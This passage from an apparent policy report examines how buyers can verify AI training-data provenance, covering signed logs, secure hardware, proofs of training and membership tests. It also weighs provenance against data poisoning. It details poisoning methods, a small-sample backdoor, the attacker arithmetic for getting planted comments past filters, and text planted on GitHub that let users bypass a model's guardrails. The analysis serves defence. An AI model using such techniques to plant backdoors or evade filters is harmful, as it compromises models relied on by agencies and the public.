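The LOGZONE case also shows how wrong a self-assessment can be. The company gave itself a perfect score of 110 on the NIST standard for protecting sensitive defence information. In 2024, assessors from the Pentagon's Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center found that its actual score was negative, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Scores can fall below zero because assessors subtract points for each unmet requirement, and some requirements are worth several points.

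The Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme for contractors is meant to make such errors less common. Contractors that handle less sensitive information can assess themselves, while many others need an outside assessment. The centre that assessed LOGZONE is responsible for the highest tier. The Navy could not rely on LOGZONE's perfect score until someone else checked it, though one fraud settlement can't show how common inflated scores are.

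OMB's software policy also let agencies require an outside assessment for critical products, and let them accept one in place of a self-attestation. Under the final form, a company that submitted an outside assessment didn't have to sign the form, according to *What Does CISAs Secure Software Development Form Mean for Contractors*, by the law firm Wiley. The agency would get better evidence but lose the company's signed promise, which would be useful in a later legal claim. An agency buying an AI system could ask for both an outside assessment and a signed promise.

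Training data would be harder for outsiders to assess than a contractor's network. The Pentagon's assessors work from a fixed list of 110 requirements and can inspect the contractor's systems. No comparable list exists for filtering web data, and NSA and its partners consider it too early to prescribe methods, so two competent assessors might reach different conclusions about the same developer. One practitioner at the March 2025 meeting said that even the results of assessments under FedRAMP, the US government's established scheme for cloud services, are always negotiated.

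An assessor could usefully test a process-based attestation by checking the logs to see whether the filters ran on all the data, and by repeating the planted-document test with examples the developer had never seen. The assessor could not certify that nothing malicious remained in trillions of tokens.

The benefits agency alone probably couldn't persuade a large developer to admit an assessor. But one assessment could serve every agency that buys a product built on the same base model, much as one software attestation was valid across the federal government. Lipner considered that common baseline a main advantage of the old system, because agencies did not need scarce experts to write their own requirements. Now that each agency sets its own rules, the agencies sharing an assessment would have to agree on what the assessor should check.

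## How a provenance claim can be checked

Suppose the benefits agency's integrator says that the assistant's base model was trained on a particular dataset. To confirm this, someone other than the developer would have to establish that the developer used this dataset and nothing else. Ruling out other data is harder. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes a public data trust, gives the example of a developer that trains a model first on data it scraped privately and then on the trust's data. Even if every record of the second stage were genuine, the model would still contain whatever it learned in the first.

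### Signed logs made during training

One solution is to have another organisation run the training and keep the records. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a prototype platform from Ghent University that produces a signed bill of materials for every model it trains. A job goes through these steps:

1. An engineer uploads a dataset, a model to train, and settings such as the number of passes through the data.
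2. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment where the engineer can't run any other code.
3. It computes SHA-256 hashes of the inputs and outputs, including the dataset, the trained model and the logs.
4. It lists these hashes in a record of the job and signs the record with the platform's secret key.
5. It creates a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format, linked to that record, and signs it too.

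A buyer can check both signatures with the platform's public key, and can recompute the hashes if it has copies of the dataset and model. Otherwise, it can ask the platform to recompute them from the stored files, which means trusting the platform again.

The researchers timed training jobs that lasted from 13 to 231 seconds on a consumer graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI training. Producing the signed records added 0.35 to 0.39 seconds, however long the training took. The tests varied the number of passes through the data, so they don't show how long it would take to hash many terabytes. But hashing is fast and would probably be a tiny part of the cost of pre-training.

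The bigger drawback is that the platform is less flexible. The prototype handles only simple prediction tasks on images and tables, and developers can't bring their own training code, because unvetted code could falsify the records. A leading developer that constantly changes its training software is unlikely to accept these limits. The buyer also has to trust the platform's operator to run it honestly and protect its signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform.

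No single platform could observe the whole supply chain in the benefits agency example. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025), a project with UK government funding, proposes linking signed records from different organisations. A dataset's record contains its hash, source, licence and access time. Another record groups the datasets used for one model, and others cover the training code, the settings and the model's parameters. A verifier can start with the deployed model and follow the links back to the data, checking the signature and hash at each step.

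Unless someone independent observed the training, the link between a dataset and a model rests only on the developer's word. A developer could train on one dataset and sign a record naming another. Safronov and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on the honesty of dataset providers and signers, and that "trusted" does not necessarily mean "secure".

The paper also lists detecting data poisoning among the system's uses. The system compares hashes, so it could catch only changes made after signing. The paper reports no measurements of overhead. For very large datasets, it suggests signing hashes of only a sample of the data. If the sample covered 1% of the blocks in a dataset, someone who altered a single block would have a 99% chance of escaping notice. The paper leaves for future work how to withdraw signatures after a dataset turns out to be poisoned.

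### Training inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can replace some of the trust placed in people with trust in a chip maker. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer designed to keep programs and data safe even from the machine's operator. When a program starts there, the hardware computes the program's hash and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Engineers also call this signed statement an attestation, though it comes from a chip rather than a supplier's executive. A verifier compares the hash with the hash of a program it has already inspected. If the program also hashes the training data and the finished model, the signed statement can show which code turned which data into which model.

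At least one tool already links a fine-tuned model to its training data. AICert, which Vandendriessche and colleagues review, ties the training settings, dataset hashes and resulting parameters together in a proof backed by a security chip. This is harder for pre-training. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains that most secure hardware now available is in CPUs, where full-scale training is often impractical because large models need fast GPUs. It proposes keeping a small trusted program in the protected area, sending the heavy computation to ordinary GPUs, and recomputing a random sample of their results.

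Newer GPUs have a secure mode of their own. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that it slowed language models on Nvidia's B200 chips by 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard software. Both work for Confidential.ai, and their figures are for running a model, not training one. Part of the slowdown comes from encrypting traffic between GPUs, so it could be worse in a training run across thousands of GPUs. Nobody seems to have published a demonstration of pre-training a large model entirely inside secure hardware.

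Running models this way is closer to routine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, and proposes a similar arrangement for assessing public grants. The benefits agency could use such a service to confirm that the model answering its caseworkers is the one it bought, but not to verify how that model was trained.

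Researchers have repeatedly found side-channel attacks that extract secrets from secure hardware using clues such as the timing of a computation. The hardware's signed statement covers only what happened inside the protected area. If the developer loaded a model that it had already trained elsewhere on undeclared data, the statement would be accurate but incomplete. To rule this out, the verifier would need evidence that training began from random parameters.

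### Replaying parts of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a training transcript, which consists of the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints (copies of the model's parameters saved during training). In principle, a verifier could use the transcript to repeat the run and see whether it produced the same model. Developers would probably refuse to hand over so much confidential material, and repeating every run would cost too much. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud calculated in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined.

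They introduced the term "proof of training data" for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a model. Their own proposal has three main parts:

- Fixed starting point: the developer uses a hash of the dataset to generate the model's initial parameters and the order of the training data. Changing one character in one document changes both, so it is very hard to invent another dataset afterwards that fits the same model.
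- Memory test: a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The verifier checks whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the developer says came just before it. A sample of 1% of the data is enough.
- Partial replay: where something looks suspicious, the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting parameters.

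The first two add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and any replay adds more. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens. The researchers also confirmed the memory effect in models with up to 1 billion parameters. Their tests detected transcripts that joined two training runs or contained made-up checkpoints.

Undeclared data is much harder to catch. The memory test can't find it because the verifier doesn't have the hidden documents. When Choi and colleagues secretly added code equal to 5% of the data between two checkpoints, the parameters changed by a suspicious amount, and a replay confirmed the problem. But that 5% was about 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as many as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to poison their largest model. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect small additions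 that could insert a backdoor.

Two training runs on the same data give slightly different parameters because of hardware noise, so the verifier has to allow a margin of error, and a small addition to the data can go undetected within it. OPEN-1B's exactly repeatable training removes this margin, but so far only for a small model. Choi and colleagues' method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because that data doesn't exist before training starts.

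Replay also requires a verifier that has suitable hardware and that the developer trusts with the data, code and parameters. Unless the buyer can repeat the work itself, it has to trust the verifier's report.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted verifier. The developer first publishes commitments, which are short values that fix the data and parameters without revealing them. It then expresses each training step as a huge set of equations and generates a proof that its secret values satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof, often within seconds, and a false one has almost no chance of passing. The buyer has to trust only the cryptography and the software that implements it.

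Generating a proof of training is slow, even for a single step. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports proofs for single steps of LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only a small set of added parameters. The models had 3 billion to 13 billion parameters, and each step used one training example. Each proof took 122 to 249 seconds to generate on one data-centre GPU, and the cryptographic commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Checking a proof took less than four seconds.

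If the benefits agency's integrator fine-tuned a model on 3,000 case summaries, one at a time, the proofs alone would take roughly four to nine days on one GPU. An agency might accept that delay for a sensitive system, but proving pre-training would take far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the time to prove a fine-tuning step at about 1,000 times the time to run it. At that ratio, proving a two-month pre-training run would take more than 160 years on the same hardware.

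Some systems are faster because they prove something other than provenance. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their method a proof of training, but it proves how well a finished model scores on text that an auditor chooses after the developer has committed to the parameters. They estimate that proving the main operations would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The proof doesn't show which data the model learned from, and the researchers warn against treating it as a guarantee of provenance.

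*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a system intended to prove provenance. An authority signs a record of an approved dataset, and a proof ties that record to a fine-tuned model without proving the training steps. The paper reports a test on a model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. It gives the proving time as 1.45 seconds in one place and 122 seconds in another.

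A more serious problem is that the proof does not cover the training itself. It shows only that the authority signed the record, that the provider correctly calculated how the model's parameters changed, and that it combined the two in a further calculation. A dishonest provider could apparently attach the record of an approved dataset to a model trained on other data.

ZkAudit comes closer to what a buyer would want. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the developer first commits to its data and model and proves that the data produced the model. Auditors can then ask for calculations on the committed material. In principle, the benefits agency could ask how many pages came from a fraudulent advice site and receive a proven answer without seeing any other page. The demonstration that Liang and colleagues cite used an image model with only 3.5 million parameters, and proving each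 training step took 328 seconds.

| Method | Largest demonstration | Reported cost | What the buyer has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log signed by a training platform | Small models for images and tables | About 0.4 seconds per job | The platform's operator, software and signing key |
| Linked records from several signers | No measured training run | Not measured | Everyone who signed a record |
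| Secure hardware | Fine-tuning; no large pre-training run | 1–3% for running a model; more with standard software | The chip maker and the program it ran |
| Proof of training data | 124 million parameters and 8.8 billion tokens | 1.3% of training compute, plus any replay | A verifier with access to the data and model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Single fine-tuning steps at 13 billion parameters | About 1,000 times the training step | The cryptography and its software |

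An integrator could realistically use several of these methods for its own fine-tuning. Only the developer could provide the evidence for the base model, and nobody has publicly demonstrated any of the methods on a pre-training run the size of Beam's.

The page with the false appeal deadline would pass every check in the table because these methods test only claims about identity and integrity, and a wrong deadline doesn't make either claim false.

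### Testing a finished model for a known document

A buyer who has only the finished model can use a membership test to check whether a document of concern was in the training data. The test measures how well the model predicts the document, one token at a time. An unusually good prediction suggests that it was. The tester also needs to test similar documents that the model can't have seen, because any capable model will predict simple or formulaic text well.

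These tests are not reliable enough to settle a dispute. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research as showing that the tests can neither reliably confirm nor rule out that a particular record was used, especially in large models. The fading that Choi and colleagues observed is probably part of the reason. Their verifier had checkpoints from just before and just after the model saw each text, but a buyer usually has only the final model.

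Suppose someone exposes the advice site as a fraud, and the agency tests whether the model was trained on the site's page about appeals. If the model can continue a long, distinctive passage from the page word for word, the passage was almost certainly in its training data. The agency still wouldn't know which site it came from, because the attacker posted similar pages elsewhere. If the model can't continue the passage, the agency learns little, because a model may pick up a false rule from pages it can't recite.

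The agency may not be able to run the test, because many commercial services don't reveal the probabilities it requires. The system from Liang and colleagues could help, because it would let the developer prove how well its model predicts a document chosen by an auditor, without revealing the model's parameters. This would prevent the developer from misreporting the result, but the result would be no better as evidence that the document was in the training data. Finding out whether the model gives the false deadline would require separate tests of its behaviour.

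### Inspecting data that the developer keeps secret

Searching the developer's records would be a far better way to check a provenance claim than testing the model. But the records are confidential, so any workable arrangement has to limit who can see which ones.

Under tiered disclosure, the public might see a short summary, buyers might see a list of datasets, and an assessor bound by a confidentiality agreement might see the individual pages. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for training transcripts. The developer would first give the verifier only hashes, then supply the full data and parameters on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

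Escrow means depositing the records with a neutral third party, who may search or release them only in circumstances set out in a contract, such as the exposure of a poisoning campaign. The main advantage is that the developer can't quietly rewrite its records after a problem emerges. The escrow agent doesn't need to understand AI, but it does need to keep the records secure because they are very valuable.

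The developer could get much of the same benefit by depositing a single hash and keeping the records itself. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed an early version, in which the developer arranges the details of its training in a hash tree and signs the top value. To build the tree, a program hashes every entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one value remains. The developer can later prove that the tree includes a particular page by revealing the page's entry and one hash from each level. For the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, the proof would need about 31 hashes, or 2 kilobytes of text.

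The same structure can prove that a page is absent from the list if the list is sorted alphabetically. The developer reveals the two neighbouring entries that the page's address would fall between. For the agency, this would be much stronger evidence than a failed membership test. But the tree shows only what was on the list when the developer made it. An assessor would still have to confirm that the list was sorted and matched the data used in training.

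Secure hardware offers another way to keep both sides' data confidential. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system in which a developer uploads an encrypted model and an auditor uploads encrypted test code and data. The hardware runs the tests in a protected environment and publishes only an overall result, with a signed statement identifying the model and tests that produced it. The system is meant for safety tests on models, but a similar one could compare a developer's list of web addresses with a government's confidential block list without either side showing its list to the other.

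Outside assessors have also begun to work inside the laboratories. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

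It is unclear whether either arrangement extends to training data. Employee-like access could include it, but many employees of a large developer may have no reason to see the pre-training data. An agency that wants to rely on such an assessor should ask whether the assessor can search the data for particular sites and compare the developer's records with the files that the training software loaded.

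## How much assurance provenance gives against poisoning

A provenance record can stop an attack on training data only if a clean version of the data once existed and someone saved its hash. Comparing the current data's hash with the saved one then exposes the change. The page with the false appeal deadline never had a clean version, so the records become useful only after someone finds the page by other means.

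The table below applies this to six attacks. It assumes favourable conditions: suppliers filled in their records honestly, the bill of materials includes hashes, developers checked content credentials before training, and an independent party signed a log of every page used in training. "Prevents" means the measure can keep the poison out of the model. "Detects" means a check would reveal the tampering. "Helps trace" means the record is useful once someone has discovered the attack.

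| Attack | Bill of materials | Content credentials | Attestation | Verified training log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-view poisoning | Prevents, if it has hashes from the time of listing and the trainer discards mismatches | Prevents, if the trainer accepts only the original signer | Nothing by itself, but it can commit the developer to checking hashes | Helps trace: it shows which image the trainer received |
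| Frontrunning poisoning | Helps trace: it names the snapshot | Nothing: the site's signature would cover the bad edit too | Nothing by itself, but it can commit the developer to using reviewed snapshots | Helps trace: it shows which version of the article went into training |
| Ordinary malicious pages | Helps trace, if it lists sites or crawl dates | Helps trace: it links pages signed with the same key | Prevents the use of known bad sources only, because nobody can promise to exclude unknown ones | Helps trace: it shows whether a given page went into training |
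| Tampering inside the developer's systems | Detects, if someone recomputes a hash that predates the change | Detects changes to signed files, but not the addition of unsigned ones | Nothing: the signer may not know about it | Detects data that doesn't match the approved set |
| Poisoned fine-tuning set | Helps trace: it names the dataset and its seller | Helps trace, if the seller signed the delivery | Helps trace, if the seller must report later discoveries | Helps trace: it shows which models learned from the set |
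| Compromised upstream model | Helps trace: it names the model and version | Helps trace at best: it may name the model that generated a file | Helps trace, if the upstream developer must report problems | Detects a swapped model file, but only helps trace a model that was bad on release |

Most of the table entries where provenance stops or reveals an attack are in the rows for split-view poisoning and tampering inside the developer's systems, where a clean version existed before the attack. A swapped model file is a similar case. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on tampering with AI systems, describes an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and substitutes it for the real one. The report calls signed hashes of the parameters the most promising defence. Hashes help less during training, because the parameters change at every step and there is no fixed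 value to compare against.

The best protection against frontrunning is a delay. Carlini and colleagues estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of Wikipedia vandalism that editors correct in time from 50% to 90%. Attackers could still target articles that few editors watch. A bill of materials could show a buyer whether the developer used a delayed snapshot, but the protection would come from the editors' corrections.

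### When someone computes the hash

Suppose a curator lists a photograph of a stop sign in February and publishes its hash. The domain hosting the photograph expires in April, and an attacker buys the domain and puts up a different picture. A trainer who downloads the picture in May gets a different hash and discards it. If the curator had published no hash, the trainer could only hash the picture that arrived in May. That hash would match the attacker's picture at every later check, and a signed training log would correctly show that nobody had altered the picture since the download.

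Even hashing a dataset's items on the day of publication may be too late to guard against poisoning. COYO-700M, a dataset of 747 million images, took nearly a year to collect. According to Carlini and colleagues, 0.1% of the images were already on expired domains that anyone could buy for less than $1,000 on the day of its release in August 2022. Curators therefore need to compute each hash when they first collect the item.

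The hash also has to cover the images themselves, and someone has to check it. The curators of LAION-5B, a list of five billion images, released a version that hashed only the addresses and captions. PubFig and FaceScrub, two collections of celebrity faces, included hashes of the images, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

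A perceptual hash barely changes when someone resizes a picture, so using one would let trainers keep more of the harmless data that ordinary hash checks reject. The researchers advise against relying on it for security because an attacker can design a poisoned picture whose hash matches the original's.

NSA and its partners point out that web crawls have no original, curated version to hash. They suggest relying on consensus instead, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would make an attack harder, but perhaps not by much. An attacker who posts the same claim in comments on thousands of unrelated sites, as in the scenario that Graf and colleagues studied, would create the appearance of consensus. The rule would also exclude a lot of accurate information that only one or two sites publish, such as the opening hours of a local benefits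 office.

### What random inspection can find

If hashes can't show whether a page was malicious from the start, a developer could have people read a random sample of its data. Suppose that *k* of the *N* documents in a dataset are poisoned. Each random pick misses the poisoned documents with probability 1 − *k*/*N*, so the chance that a sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them is:

P = 1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)^*n*

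The formula treats the picks as independent, which makes almost no difference when the sample is a small part of the dataset. If a dataset of 1 billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the number Souly and colleagues used, a random sample of 1 million has only about a 22% chance of including at least one of them. Raising the chance to 95% takes a sample of about 12 million, which would take 100 people about a year to review at one minute per document.

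These figures assume that reviewers recognise every poisoned document they read. If they recognise only a fraction *r*, then *rk* replaces *k* in the formula.

| Share of poisoned documents that reviewers recognise | Chance of finding at least one in a sample of 1 million | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 22% | 12 million |
| 50% | 12% | 24 million |
| 10% | 2.5% | 120 million |
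| 1% | 0.25% | More than the whole dataset |

In the last row, reading all 1 billion documents once would still give only a 92% chance of spotting one.

Low recognition rates are realistic for some attacks. A reviewer who doesn't know the benefits rules would probably pass the page with the false deadline. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, an attack on fine-tuning data in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of the attack. If reviewers can't recognise the poison at all, reviewing a larger sample doesn't help.

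Sampling also becomes less effective as datasets grow, if the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays the same. Reflection's team had 97 billion documents left after removing exact duplicates. If 250 of those were poisoned, a random sample of 1 million would have about a 0.3% chance of including at least one. The sample would need about 1.2 billion documents to raise that chance to 95%.

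Larger attacks are much easier to find. In their full-dose experiments, Hu and colleagues used about half a million poisoned documents to train an agent to run a malicious command. If a dataset of 1 billion documents contained that many, a random sample of 6,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If reviewers recognized only 10% of the poisoned documents they saw, they would need a sample of about 60,000, which is still affordable. The 250-document attack is harder to catch by sampling, but its documents contained gibberish that any reviewer would notice.

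Finding one poisoned document doesn't remove the rest. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor. To cut 250 poisoned documents to 100 by inspection alone, reviewers would have to read about 600 million of the 1 billion documents, even if they recognised every poisoned one they read. In practice, they might need to read far fewer, because after finding one, the developer could search the whole dataset for the same trigger phrase or wording.

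Provenance records can make inspection more efficient by showing reviewers where to look. Suppose the developer can use its records to pick out 10 million pages from recently registered domains. If all 250 poisoned pages were among them, a sample of about 120,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling from the full billion would take a hundred times as many pages for the same chance. This search would miss poisoned comments posted on long-established sites.

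Small datasets are easier to check for poisoning. If 250 of the integrator's 3,000 case summaries contained visibly false advice, a random sample of about 35 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

### The case for keeping records

Provenance records can be useful even if they don't prevent poisoning. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says developers will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, "if at all", so it asks them to document how they obtained the data, where it came from and how they used it. The record should include at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time of collection. When someone reports an attack, the developer can then check whether the poisoned pages are in its data.

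This is the most convincing argument for provenance, because the alternative, testing the finished model for signs of a particular document, is unreliable. But provenance only helps here if someone discovers the attack and tells developers about it. The University of Oxford (2026) interviewed nine experts involved in work on AI bills of materials, and its preliminary findings list the lack of a global repository of AI vulnerabilities among the main challenges. Software users can look up newly reported flaws in public catalogues. Without something similar for poisoned data, an agency could have excellent records and not know what to search for.

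A quick answer also doesn't repair the model. Graf and colleagues note that removing the effects of poisoned pre-training data may require retraining from scratch, so an agency would probably have to switch to another model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers, so that one compromised model doesn't affect everything. Two developers could have trained on the same poisoned page, though, and the agency would need page-level records from both to find out. It would also need its own logs of the assistant's answers to identify claimants already given the wrong deadline.

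Provenance records may also deter insiders. Banerjee and Aarne consider employees of AI developers moderately likely to attempt an attack, and think that the threat of prosecution deters some of them. They recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, a rule that more than one person must approve any change to a dataset, and a record of every filter and transformation. Such records should make that threat more credible, because an employee's name and account would appear in them. Nobody seems to have measured the effect. The law is also unsettled, since US prosecutors have apparently not tested the main computer crime statute on an employee who tampers with a model through legitimate access. Senior executives can often override security controls, and a stranger who posts comments anonymously never appears in the developer's logs.

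Records also let developers exclude sources with a bad history. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) considers a stricter approach, collecting data only from trusted sources, but warns that those sources may be unreliable and that good training data is scarce. Both approaches work poorly when the malicious text is on a respectable site.

Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public repositories on GitHub, a widely used site for sharing code. They say DeepSeek R1 learned from the text during training, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. This was one person's demonstration, not a controlled experiment, so it is hard to tell how much the training data contributed. But few developers would want to exclude GitHub, so the defence would have to work on individual repositories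 or files.

Accountability is the other main benefit, provided nobody can rewrite the records after an incident. NSA and its partners recommend a signed, append-only ledger, in which users can add entries but can't change old ones. They advise developers to check the database's certificate before each training run, and to stop and audit the data if the check fails. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) suggests recording the dataset's hashes in such a ledger before training begins, which would serve the same purpose as depositing a hash with an escrow agent.

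This kind of accountability works best when someone in the supply chain has broken a promise. In the benefits agency example nobody did, and whoever wrote the false page may be impossible to identify. The agency might have to pay to replace the model unless the contract made the supplier responsible for that cost.

### The case against relying on them

The most serious objection is that complete records could make a buyer overconfident. In *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, Sackley argues that the UK should treat data provenance as national infrastructure. He makes a reasonable case that safety audits focus on model outputs and neglect training data, and that no single UK body is responsible for the problem. But he also says provenance can prove that training data is "clean, verified, and auditable". Provenance can help make data verified and auditable, but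 it can't show that the data is clean.

An official who took "clean" literally might decide that no further tests were necessary. Nobody appears to have measured how often buyers make this mistake, so the objection is plausible but unproven. The experts the University of Oxford interviewed seem to share part of it, since the preliminary findings describe AI bills of materials as "necessary but not sufficient". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, recommends combining provenance with better filtering and validation of the data, and probably with continuous monitoring of the model's outputs. A buyer can reduce the risk of overconfidence by asking separately what the supplier did to look for malicious content.

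Vought made a related complaint that software attestations put compliance ahead of genuine investment in security. Lipner replied that the form only asked suppliers to state that they followed certain practices, and didn't require a separate document describing how. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered too few of NIST's recommended practices. For training data, either side could be right, depending on what the agency requests. A developer that already keeps page addresses and dates can agree to search them with little extra work, and the search could help in an incident. If an agency instead collects a file with all 50 of the G7's elements and never connects it to anything, the supplier has done extra work for almost no security benefit.

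Storage is a stronger objection to keeping a complete history of the training run than to keeping every page's address, crawl time and hash, which a large developer can easily do. Banerjee and Aarne discuss saving the parameters, the data and other details at every training step, and expect that this would create major storage problems. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one copy takes 200 gigabytes. Saving a copy at each of 100,000 steps would take 20 petabytes, not counting the data and other details. A public buyer worried about poisoned web pages would get most of the benefit from the page records, which are much smaller.

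Banerjee and Aarne also warn that many security measures, such as requiring two people to approve every change to a dataset, slow down a developer's staff. They call for research into making these measures easier to use, because developers may otherwise not adopt them.

The last objection is that a published list of sources could help attackers. In the attacks that Carlini and colleagues studied, the attacker knew which web addresses to target because the curators had published them. Secrecy may also protect a developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne argue that attackers who don't know how the filters work will find it harder to write text that passes them.

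Graf and colleagues show that secrecy isn't a complete defence. Their hypothetical attacker doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit or a developer will keep, so it posts on a very large number of pages. The attacker can also test the text on filtering tools that other developers have released.

Still, an attacker without this information has to make far more attempts. By their estimates, getting 250 poisoned comments into the data would take about 190,000 attempts. An attacker with a list of the pages that had comments and passed the filters last time could avoid most of the failed ones. If the next crawl and the filters treated those pages the same way, a few hundred attempts might be enough.

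This is a good reason not to publish a full list of pages, but it doesn't justify refusing to keep one privately. Similarly, a developer can show an outside assessor how its filters performed on planted test documents without publishing the filters. Curators of image lists such as LAION-400M can't keep the addresses secret, because trainers need them to download the images, so they have to rely on hashes.

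## Tests and data filtering as further evidence

Provenance records can't show whether a page was malicious from the start, so a buyer also needs evidence about the text itself or about how the finished model behaves. The developer's filters provide most of the evidence about the text, while tests provide evidence about the model's behaviour. A buyer or its assessor can run some of these tests without the developer's help.

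### How well filters catch planted text

Developers filter web data mainly to make their models more capable. In the pipeline that Graf and colleagues tested, rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages with planted comments, the language check kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of what remained. Removing duplicates made no difference. Overall, 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived, compared with 7.2% of the pages with their original comments, so the filters barely distinguished between them.

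Filters for code have the same weakness. Poison Fountain, a service popular with some opponents of AI, feeds crawlers text and code containing deliberate errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found made-up facts, broken logic or misused software functions in 66.5% of its code samples. Yet a public filtering pipeline kept 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. The paper concludes that such pipelines check a document's format but not whether its content is correct. It also reports finding 564 documents from this and similar tools in Common Crawl.

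Crude poison is easier to catch. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every planted text as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to disguise the texts. Another common filter discards text with high perplexity, on the theory that planted text reads oddly. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), such a filter, set to discard no more than 5% of clean examples, caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), one setting removed 15% of the poisoned examples and 18% of the clean ones. Discarding examples at random would probably have worked better in both cases.

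Results for fine-tuning data vary widely. *GradSentry* (2026) reports a method that found every poisoned example in all 16 settings tested. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three anomaly detectors and an AI judge on a mix of 100 natural-looking poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones, and most configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The two papers used different attacks and detectors, so both results can be right, but an integrator can't assume that a filter with a perfect published score will work on its own dataset. *TraceGuard* (2026) tested a filter for captioned images against 19 attack configurations and describes it as a useful defence but not a guarantee.

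Filtering is more promising when the developer knows what to look for. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline that removes material related to biological threats. A check against a list of terms clears about 92% of documents for training, and a small classifier examines the rest. The filtering uses an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. A developer could use the same approach to find pages about benefit appeals and have specialists check them, but could not do this for every subject an attacker might choose.

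Along with a filter's results on planted test documents, an agency can ask what share of clean documents it wrongly removes. It can also ask about three measures that Graf and colleagues propose:

- handling user comments separately from a page's main text
- giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in
- comparing each page with earlier crawls and flagging new user comments

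The last measure works only for pages that an earlier crawl visited.

### The arithmetic of a 99% filter

Suppose an attacker needs *k* poisoned documents to survive a filter that removes a fraction *f* of them. On average, the attacker must plant:

n = *k* / (1 − *f*)

If 250 surviving documents are enough and the filter removes 99%, the attacker must plant 25,000 (250 / 0.01). The number would be 2,500 with a 90% filter and 250,000 with a 99.9% filter. For an attacker who posts comments on other people's sites, a 99% filter added to the existing filters would raise Graf and colleagues' estimate from 190,000 attempts to about 19 million.

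The figure of 25,000 depends on several assumptions:

- **250 documents are enough.** That figure comes from the gibberish backdoor, and other behaviours may take far more.
- **The crawler collects every planted document.** If it misses half of them, the attacker needs twice as many.
- **Each document has an independent 1% chance of surviving.** Even then, 25,000 is only an average, and a 95% chance of getting at least 250 through would take about 28,000. If the documents are all alike, the filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none.
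- **The developer doesn't investigate what the filter catches.** If thousands of rejected pages contain the same odd phrase, the developer can search for the phrase and delete the survivors too.

Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" partly because the attacker has to choose the text before the developer inspects the data. But the developer benefits from this only if it looks at what its filters reject.

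Filters that can't recognise poison still reduce the number of poisoned documents, and that number seems to matter more than their share of the data. By the formula, the 5.5% survival rate alone means that about 4,500 planted comments must reach the filters for 250 to get through. A developer loses some of this benefit by collecting more pages to replace the discarded ones.

### Why acceptance tests miss backdoors

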